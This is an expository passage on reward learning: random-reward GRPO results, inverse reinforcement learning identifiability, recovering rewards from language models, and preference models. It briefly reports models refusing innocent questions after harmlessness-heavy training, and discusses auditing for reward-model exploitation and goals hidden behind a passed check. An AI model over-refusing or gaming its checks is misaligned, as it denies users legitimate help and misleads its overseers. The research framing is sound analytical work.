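The policy gradient multiplies each reward by the direction that would make the sampled response more probable. If the reward is independent of the response, the average update is the average reward times the average direction. That average direction is zero, because probabilities sum to one and can't all rise together. A language model rewarded by coin toss should therefore drift without systematically improving.

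Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematical problems, started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding each response with probability one half raised it by 21.4. With random or wrong-label rewards, the accuracy of Llama 3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or fell.

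Shao and colleagues attributed much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code, which it could not run. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added about 10 points, or roughly half the gain.

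Prompting alone easily brought out the habit. Starting responses with a sentence about using Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. A prompt of Latin placeholder text raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 68.8%, though not every irrelevant prompt helped. Its starting score of 49.4% was therefore partly an effect of the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared reported scores, including those in *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations to expose discrepancies.

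### How clipping could favour old habits

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, and it uses clipping to keep the policy from moving too far. With the typical limit of 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes a token's probability up once it is 20% above its value when the model wrote the batch, and a negative advantage no longer pushes it down once it is 20% below.

Suppose a token started with a probability of 0.02, and earlier updates on the batch have raised it to 0.026, above the clipping limit of 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.024. Random rewards now give an advantage of +1 or −1 with equal chance. These would average to zero, but clipping removes the effect of the +1 and leaves that of the −1, so the average is −0.5. For a token that started at 0.85, the limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits increases in the probability of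 rare tokens but not of common ones. Shao and colleagues argue that this concentrates a model on what it already tends to write, which helps only if those habits lead to correct answers.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Runs without clipping did not reliably improve, though some did well by chance. Two of the three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so those runs are a weaker comparison. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

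Chen and colleagues dispute the clipping explanation. When they trained the same model on random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could get worse. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio doesn't rule out the explanation, because random noise tends to cancel over many updates, leaving a consistent bias to accumulate. If the noise in each update were 17 times the bias, the accumulated bias would match the accumulated noise after about 17², or 289, updates. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against the explanation.

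Their explanation is that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most responses are already correct. With 16 responses, the advantage that correct responses lose is 4 on average if eight are correct, but 1.75 if 14 are. In their experiments, a distilled Llama model improved, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. However, the loss is also 1.75 when only two responses are correct, and it always equals all the advantage that correct responses would have had under accurate rewards. This calculation may explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve.

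### Memorised problems and the evidence from 2026

A rival explanation is that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on newly generated calculations, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

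Shao and colleagues' own results fit this pattern. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students. On AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the models did, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so small differences are weak evidence.

Contamination can't fully explain why random rewards help, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic problems and trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with published training stages. Random rewards did little for the checkpoint at the end of pre-training but helped a lot for one taken slightly later, after some training on higher-quality and task-focused data. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement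 Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that the effect of random rewards also depended on the prompts. With 100 mathematics prompts, random rewards helped Qwen but made OLMo 3 much worse at mathematics. With 10,000 varied prompts, Qwen gained little on MATH and got worse on a second mathematics test, while OLMo 3 got worse in every area tested. The two prompt sets differ in both size and variety, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of broader prompts from that of repeating each prompt less often.

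| Model | Test | Before | After random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Shao and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 49.4% | 70.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, no clipping (Chen and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 65.6% | 76.6% by step 100, then a sharp drop |
| OLMo 3, mathematics prompts (Clay and colleagues) | GSM8K | 86% | About 32% |
| OLMo-2, end of pre-training (Mao and colleagues) | New arithmetic | 2.5% | 6.8% on average |
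| OLMo-2, slightly later (Mao and colleagues) | New arithmetic | 13.5% | 40.3% on average |

The eight runs averaged in the last row varied widely, and the four that reached 59% to 77.5% produced most of the gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also trained both OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. The accuracy of the responses therefore can't explain why the later checkpoint learns more.

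Another test replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The training seems to strengthen a way of responding to mathematics prompts, even when those prompts contain no real problem.

If rewards are random and the answer key is used only for testing, replacing the key with any other provably leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. The improvement must therefore come from what the model and prompts already contain. The 2026 experiments show that memorised tests can't fully explain the improvement, but they don't establish how much clipping contributes, which *Checking the Checkers* still calls an open question.

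None of these experiments contradicts the zero-gradient theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to GRPO with clipping, because clipping makes the average update nonzero. Without clipping, the average update is zero, but individual updates are not, and hundreds of them can change a network substantially. Chen and colleagues show that the effects of these updates don't always cancel on average. When the policy chooses between two answers, unclipped random updates tend to make it more decisive if the likelier answer has a probability below about 82%, and less decisive above that. This effect depends on the square of the step size, so a theorem about the gradient doesn't capture it. The theorem also implies nothing about where a noisy run will end. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost any training that strengthened its existing habits raised its score.

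## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to write a reward for. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models to find out what the models' training rewarded.

Different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and observing that behaviour cannot distinguish between them. In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards are compatible with a given optimal policy in a finite MDP. A reward of zero everywhere is always compatible, because it makes every policy optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives another simple example, a reward that is positive for the observed action in each state and zero for the others. Ng and Russell's method chose the reward that most clearly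 favoured the observed policy over its rivals, but that isn't evidence that the chosen reward is the right one.

The cart on its two-place track shows how loose the constraint is. Call the rewards for staying at Left, moving from Left, staying at Right and moving from Right $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. With gamma at 0.9, moving once and then staying is optimal whenever

$$0.1b + 0.9c \ge a \quad\text{and}\quad 1.9c - 0.9b \ge d.$$

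An observer who knows that the cart behaves optimally therefore learns two inequalities about four unknown numbers.

### What different agents reveal

In their catalogue of reward transformations, Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function that takes a reward and returns data. They group rewards that give the same data and call this grouping an invariance partition. Unlimited data can reveal which group contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is. Rewards can also be grouped by the result they give in a particular use, such as computing an optimal policy. The data are sufficient for that use if all rewards in the same data group give the same result.

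Skalse and colleagues apply this to three kinds of agent. An optimal agent takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ is the action's optimal value minus the state's optimal value, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by $1/\beta$.

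| Observed policy | Reward changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal, using every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| Boltzmann-rational, with known β | Potential-based shaping and redistribution over next states |
| Maximum causal entropy, with known β | Potential-based shaping and redistribution over next states |

Each of these lists is exact, so a reward change alters the policy unless it is on the list or combines changes that are. Redistribution arises because Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the state an action leads to. It can move reward between possible next states as long as the action's expected reward stays the same, and it can assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

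An optimality-preserving transformation is much more permissive. A new reward $R'$ qualifies if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for exactly the actions that were optimal before. In other words, one can choose any new values for the states, set the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and lower the other rewards by any amount. The zero reward doesn't qualify for the cart. It would make staying at Left optimal too, and an agent that uses every optimal action would then sometimes stay there.

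How often an agent makes mistakes gives information about its rewards. For a Boltzmann-rational cart with $\beta = 1$, staying at Left is worth 1.7 less than moving, so the cart stays on about 15% of its visits. Moving from Right is worth 5.7 less than staying, so the cart moves on 0.3% of its visits. An observer can convert these frequencies back into 1.7 and 5.7. Two of the four rewards are still undetermined, because each of the two states has a potential that can be chosen freely. Cao and colleagues give the general count for rewards that depend on state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards, and the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ free.

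### Two rewards that come apart

Here are the cart's original reward and the same reward after shaping with a potential of 0 at Left and 10 at Right:

| Reward | Stay at Left | Move from Left | Stay at Right | Move from Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Shaped | 1 | 9 | 2 | −10 |

On the open track, all three kinds of agent behave identically under both rewards. If someone blocks the track so that trying to move from Left leaves the cart at Left, the best policy under the original reward is to stay, for a return of 10. Under the shaped reward, each attempt to move gives a reward of 9, so the best policy is to push against the barrier forever, which has a return of 0 under the original reward.

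This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which holds for any transition probabilities. The theorem's bonus depends on where the cart ends up, so a failed move would earn no bonus. On the open track a move from Left never fails, so the observer has no data to tell whether the reward for a failed move is 9 or 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any reward and any change to the transition probabilities, one can choose a second reward that has the same Q-values before the change, and therefore produces the same behaviour computed from them. After the change, this second reward can have any chosen expected value for each state and action affected. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, but potentials can still cause the problem shown in the table.

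The ambiguity therefore does no harm when copying an agent in the environment where it was observed, but it can make predictions of the agent's behaviour in other environments badly wrong. Making such predictions is a common reason for inferring the reward.

### Watching under different conditions

Cao and colleagues show that a second set of observations can remove almost all of the ambiguity. They consider two maximum-causal-entropy agents with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount rates. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equations

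$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')]$$

can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potentials: two rewards stay indistinguishable if shaping can turn one into the other in both environments.

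Observing the cart at a different discount rate is enough to tell the two rewards in the table apart. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a maximum-causal-entropy cart at Left stays there 18% of the time under either reward. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it stays 45% of the time under the original reward and 1% of the time under the shaped one.

The condition is hard to check as Cao and colleagues state it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount rates. They also found a case in which observing any number of agents is not enough to identify the reward. Part of the state, such as the weather, may change independently of the agent's actions. If the reward includes a bonus for sunny days, no action affects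 that bonus, so behaviour cannot reveal it. Similarly, a chatbot's behaviour cannot reveal a part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, because nothing the model writes can change what the user asked.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features makes identification easier, because there are fewer numbers to find. However, Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the matrix's rank. Cao and colleagues note that some pairs of environments that differ enough in theory to identify the reward still greatly magnify errors in the data.

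### When the agent may be irrational

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. But people plan badly in systematic ways that nobody has fully described. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person by a reward and a planner, which is any function from rewards to policies. For every policy and every reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, because a planner can output that policy whatever the reward.

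Suppose the cart moves to Right and stays there. It may be a perfect planner with the original reward, a planner with all the rewards negated that always does the worst thing, or something with no preferences that follows a fixed habit. Changing the track doesn't help distinguish the first two, because they behave identically on every track.

Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the policy. An explanation that treats the behaviour as a fixed habit contains little else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. Negating both the planner and the reward makes an explanation only a few symbols longer.

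This part of the argument is less secure than the one-line theorem, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not fully prove that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. If the shortest program for predicting someone already represents their wants and their planning, the reasonable explanation could be nearly as short as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity would hardly favour it over its negation.

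Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is to add "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation alone can't supply. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Even a modest assumption can rule out some rewards. One kind of feedback that Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* is the assumption that an agent's return is within some distance of the best possible. With its rewards negated, the cart's return is −27, while moving at every step would give 0. Assuming that the cart's return is within 5 of the best possible therefore rules out the negated rewards. It doesn't rule out the negated rewards divided by ten, where the shortfall is only 2.7, or a reward that is always zero.

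### Recovering the training reward of a language model

For a language model, engineers know the planner, at least if training runs to completion. Rearranging Lambert's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor for the prompt. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, training raised the good answer from 10% to 23.2% and so lowered the bad one from 90% to 76.8%. The difference between the two log-ratios is 1, which is the difference in reward. Rewards of 100 and 101 would have left the same probabilities as 0 and 1. Rewards for answers to different prompts aren't comparable at all.

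The theory therefore predicts that, in this case, someone with both models and the value of $\beta$ could recover every difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. Without a KL penalty, they could learn from a fully trained model only which responses tie for the highest reward.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward from Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They trained the models with PPO to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a linear score to the base model's internal representations, so that non-toxic outputs from the trained model scored higher than toxic outputs from the original. On labelled comments, the recovered scores separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

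These accuracies don't show that the method found the training reward. Both recovered scores agreed with the toxicity labels slightly better than the training reward did, so neither is the same function as the training reward. Rewording one polite message about deleting a Wikipedia page barely changed the training reward, from 5.21 to 5.28, but lowered the score recovered from the smaller model from 14.29 to 6.62.

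The amount a model changed during training also mattered less than one would expect. Training cut the smaller model's rate of toxic completions from 12.38% to 6.71% and the larger model's only from 23.65% to 22.16%, but the larger model gave the more accurate score, perhaps because its representations were richer. Behaviour still contributed, since accuracy for the smaller model dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, when the original training went badly.

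Joselowitz and colleagues found that eight versions of the score from one 60-epoch run all classified text well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. The expected ambiguity was *observed but for another reason*, because Skalse and colleagues' theorem concerns rewards that would produce exactly the same policy, whereas these scores only had to place most sentences on the correct side of a threshold.

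Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, measured the distance to the true reward as well as accuracy. They trained four models with between 135 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, then collected 20,000 pairs of completions for each, one from before training and one from after. Their method, Failure-Aware IRL, fits a score that prefers the later completion and gives extra weight to pairs that the score gets wrong or nearly ties. The distance they use, STARC, ignores shifts and changes of scale. It is 0 for equivalent scores and 2 for opposite ones, and two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.41 apart. These are some of their results for Pythia-410M:

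| Method | F1 (classification) | AUC (ranking) | Distance to true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, failures found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, failures found by its own margins | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier is further from the true reward than either standard method. Patel and colleagues write that this kind of version is closest to it, but their own figures contradict that. The closest version uses toxicity labels, so it doesn't infer the reward from behaviour alone.

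Stricter requirements on difficult pairs also provably leave fewer candidate rewards. But the extra strictness comes from the algorithm, not from the model's behaviour, so it may eliminate the true reward. The recovered scores were still useful. Retraining a model on a failure-aware score reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard method and 4% for the true reward.

The strongest evidence of recovery comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026). In *IR³*, they used Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, and five known reward models. For each prompt, they mixed one response from the trained model with four from the starting model. They then trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. With unlimited data, the best possible score for this task is the log-ratio in the formula above plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which is as much as the theory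 allows anyone to recover.

The recovered scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards, and ordered 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. Beigi and colleagues then retrained the starting model on the recovered scores. In a comparison with other methods, this closed 94% of the gap in true reward between the starting model and the original trained model. With GPT-4 as judge, the retrained model's responses won 48.1% of comparisons with the original trained model's, where 50% would mean no difference. Although the two models earned nearly the same reward, their outputs still differed noticeably, as the KL divergence from the original trained model fell only by about half, from 0.0458 to 0.024.

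Differences in reward could be inferred from a KL-trained model, as predicted and for the stated reason, though only approximately and for the kind of text that Beigi and colleagues tested. They recovered much more information about the reward than a boundary between two categories. They did not identify the reward uniquely, and they say their method doesn't need to.

### Auditing a model's goals from its outputs

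An auditor could use such a score to look for rewards that a developer didn't intend. Beigi and colleagues broke their score down into features and used them to detect responses that exploited the reward model, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They first needed perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, so the method is better for confirming a suspected exploit than for finding an unknown one.

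The theory predicts that an audit will be least reliable where conditions differ from those the auditor observed. If training rewarded one model for honesty and another for passing a check, both may give the same honest answers as long as the check works. The two rewards differ only when a dishonest answer passes the check. If that never happens during the audit, the outputs fit both rewards, just as the cart's behaviour on the open track fits both of its possible rewards. Collecting more of the same outputs won't distinguish the rewards, but changing the tools, the checks or the consequences of an action might, for the same reason that the second environment helps in Cao and colleagues' result.

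Where such experiments aren't possible, Lazzati and Metelli suggest keeping every compatible reward and choosing the decision whose worst case across them is least bad. They point out that most methods instead pick one compatible reward arbitrarily and treat it as true. If the worst case is still unacceptable, the audit has at least shown that the data are not good enough for the decision.

Even if we recovered the training reward perfectly, we wouldn't know what goal the trained network pursues, because networks can learn a goal that differs from their training reward. When we try to infer that goal from behaviour, the planner is again unknown, so Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies in full.

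None of the three language-model studies tested the failure that the theory predicts. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on rewards that agree on one set of prompts and disagree on another, then showing an auditor only the answers to the first set. If the policies were tables, with a separate entry for each prompt, the auditor could not tell the copies apart. In networks, training on the hidden prompts also changes the answers to the visible ones, so the auditor might be able to tell them apart, but the theorem does not predict how often.

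## Inferring a reward from preference comparisons

Someone who can't demonstrate a task well, or write a reward for it, may still be able to tell which of two attempts is better. Engineers train reward models on these judgements. In theory, comparisons can provide more information about a reward than behaviour does, provided that people compare enough different attempts and make mistakes in the way the theory assumes.

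### Why mistakes are informative

Skalse and colleagues study comparisons of full trajectories, which begin in a starting state and go on forever, and of fragments, which can begin anywhere and have any finite length. In the noiseless version, people always prefer the higher return. In the noisy version, they prefer the second option with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(G_2-G_1))},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two returns. Mistakes become rarer as the gap between the returns grows.

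For the cart on its two-place track, staying at Left forever has a return of 10, while moving once and then staying has a return of 27. A noiseless judge always prefers the second, so the judge's choices reveal only which return is higher. A noisy judge with $\beta = 0.1$ prefers the second about 85% of the time, and an observer who knows $\beta$ can calculate from that percentage that the returns differ by 17.

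| Comparisons | Reward changes that leave them the same |
|---|---|
| Fragments, noisy | None |
| Full trajectories, noisy | Potential-based shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
| Fragments, noiseless | Positive scaling and, in some MDPs, other changes that preserve the order of rewards and keep zero at zero |
| Full trajectories, noiseless | At least positive scaling and the same kind of shaping |

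These lists leave out rewards that the comparisons never involve, such as those for transitions that can't happen.

Noisy comparisons of fragments are so informative because a judge can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, and this gives the step's reward directly. Comparisons of full trajectories are less informative. The previous section's shaped reward for the cart had a potential of 0 at Left and 10 at Right. Since the cart always starts at Left, every full trajectory has the same return with or without shaping, so comparing full trajectories can't distinguish the shaped reward from the original. Comparing one-step fragments can, because staying at Left earns 1 under both rewards, while moving to Right earns 0 under the original and 9 under the shaped one.

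The ambiguity left by noisy comparisons doesn't affect the choice of policy in the same environment. The shaping lowers every return by the same amount, and transitions the agent can't reach never contribute to its return.

Noiseless comparisons between outcomes may not identify the best action when outcomes are random. Suppose that, in a one-step task, a safe action earns 6 and a gamble earns 10 or 0 with equal chance. The safe action is better, since the gamble averages 5. If the safe action earned 4, the three outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but the gamble would be better. Asking people to compare the gamble itself with the safe outcome would show which action is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons between such gambles determine the reward up to scaling and harmless shaping.

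How much noise helps depends on its exact form. If people made mistakes 10% of the time regardless of the difference in reward between two options, we could not infer the size of that difference from how often they chose each option.

### Answers to the same prompt

In RLHF, people usually compare two answers to one prompt. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has the same form as the noisy judge with $\beta = 1$. Someone prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

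$$p=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward. Adding a constant $C(x)$ to the reward of every answer to this prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{C(x)}$, so $p$ stays the same.

Nothing else can vary. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so the probabilities determine every gap between two answers. If two reward functions have the same gaps, they can differ only by an amount that is the same for all answers to the prompt. For example, a 73% preference means a gap of 1. If people prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to B 73% of the time, the rewards of A, B and C could be 0, 1 and 2, or 100, 101 and 102. Either way, people should prefer C to A 88% of the time, which is a testable prediction of the model.

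Each prompt has its own constant because nobody compares answers to different prompts. These constants don't affect RLHF because rescaling the probabilities in Lambert's formula removes them.

The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter under a KL penalty, even though generating text involves no gambles. The penalty makes the probability of each answer depend on how much higher its reward is than the others', which a ranking alone doesn't show. The gaps also reflect how consistently people choose. If annotators become careless and their choices drift towards 50/50, the gaps shrink, and the penalty keeps the trained model closer to the original model.

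The constants do cause trouble when engineers combine several reward models. Suppose two models both score one answer 1 point higher than another, but the first gives scores of 5 and 4 and the second gives 1 and 0. Taking the lower score for each answer, which is meant to be cautious, uses only the second model's scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

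### When the right comparisons are missing

The theorem about noisy fragments requires comparisons of fragments of every length, but datasets often pair fragments of equal length. Adding a constant to every reward then raises both totals equally, so these comparisons cannot reveal the constant, however many there are. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1 and a coin adds 1. Three moves with a coin total −2, and three without one total −3. Adding 2 to every move's reward changes the totals to 4 and 3, which still differ by 1. But if the task ends at a destination, the extra 2 can give an agent a reason to keep moving forever. A fragment that ends early collects the constant fewer times, so comparing it with one that continues would reveal the constant.

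Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with human data in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 at its destination, where the game ends. People then compared short paths generated by random actions. One group of ten had learned to choose the path with the higher total so far, while a control group had received no such instruction. The reward inferred from either group's choices often failed to produce a near-optimal policy.

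Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added 50 artificial comparisons to each dataset, each between a path that reached the destination in fewer than three steps and one that was still going after three. Near-optimal policies became more common for every group and dataset size. The artificial labels came from the true reward, so cleaner data could also have helped. But the labels made little difference to a second inference method, which assumes that people judge how far each path falls short of optimal play and doesn't have the same ambiguity. The prediction therefore held at least partly for the reason the theory gives. The experiment used a grid world with a reward built from a few known features, so it doesn't show how a neural network would behave with the same gap in its data.

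In the same experiment, a rule that always picks the path with the higher total reward predicted only 53.7% of the control group's choices, compared with 75.5% for the group trained to use it. The rule based on optimal play predicted 68.8% of the control group's choices. If people don't judge paths by their total reward, a method that assumes they do can infer the wrong reward even with unlimited data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the two rules mostly disappears in current language-model training, which treats a whole response as one decision.

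### Reward models with the same accuracy

The Bradley–Terry result assumes that the observer knows the preference probability for every pair of answers. A real dataset may contain only two answers to a prompt and one person's choice between them. If the reward were stored as a table with a separate entry for each answer, that choice would give no information about any third answer, and the best fit would put an infinite gap between the first two. A reward model's score for a new answer therefore depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

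Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much that generalisation varies. They pre-trained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size.

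On held-out comparisons from the training distribution, the 25 models were about equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then asked pairs of reward models to choose the best of 16 new summaries:

| Model size | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Same top choice, same pre-training | Same top choice, different pre-training |
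|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 65.8% | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| 770 million | 69.3% | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time. Larger models were more accurate but didn't agree more often. The results were similar for answers from a helpful assistant, where the largest models made the same top choice 54.7% of the time with shared pre-training and 43.6% of the time without it.

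The models may also have disagreed on the held-out comparisons, despite their equal accuracy. Two models that are each right 71.4% of the time, with independent mistakes, would agree on only 59% of pairs. Some of the disagreement about new summaries could therefore have already existed on the held-out comparisons. Near-ties among 16 summaries would also make exact agreement rare, even for good models.

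Tracking the reward models during RLHF gives better evidence that they diverge outside their training data. As training changed the summaries, the reward models' rankings of them became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pre-training. The reward models and their training labels stayed the same, so the change in the summaries must have caused the extra disagreement.

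The models were trained on the same labels and disagreed because of their random seeds. The pre-training seed had a particularly large effect. The constant for each prompt can't explain the disagreement, because it never changes which answer ranks higher. More labels for the same sort of summaries might reduce the disagreement, but would not directly show what people think of the unusual text that RLHF produces. Bradley–Terry identifiability *made no prediction* about the disagreement.

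Reward models can agree and still be wrong, since all of them may generalise in the same wrong direction. In the assistant task, models trained by RLHF with several reward models wrote about half of their answers as lists, though lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found similar disagreement with newer models. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, with the same data and settings. The ten models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Adding a different constant to each model's scores could produce this variation without changing how any model ranks answers, so the example doesn't show that the ten would rank answers differently.

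*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) avoids the constants by comparing rankings. It measured how often public reward models disagreed about which of two answers was better, using 300 prompts. UltraRM-13B's disagreement rate was about 10% higher with Skywork-Qwen than with Skywork-Llama. The study attributes such differences to the models' preference data, but the underlying language models differ too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they started from, whichever preference data they were trained on. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that pre-training matters.

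*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a more serious disagreement. Models trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while another reward model gave them negative ones. The difference in sign proves little by itself, because adding a constant can make any score positive or negative. But the models had learned to refuse, which suggests that the training reward model scored refusals above helpful answers. The constant that the theorem leaves open can't explain that error, because adding a constant doesn't change the ranking.

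### A language model as its own reward model

The harmless constant also makes it possible to skip the separate reward model. Recall that the reward behind a fully trained policy $\pi$ is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z(x)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is now the strength of the KL penalty and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, substituted this formula into the Bradley–Terry model. The last term cancels, leaving

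$$p=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The formula gives the probability of a human choice using only the two language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts $\pi$ to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. It needs no separate reward model and doesn't sample new text during training.

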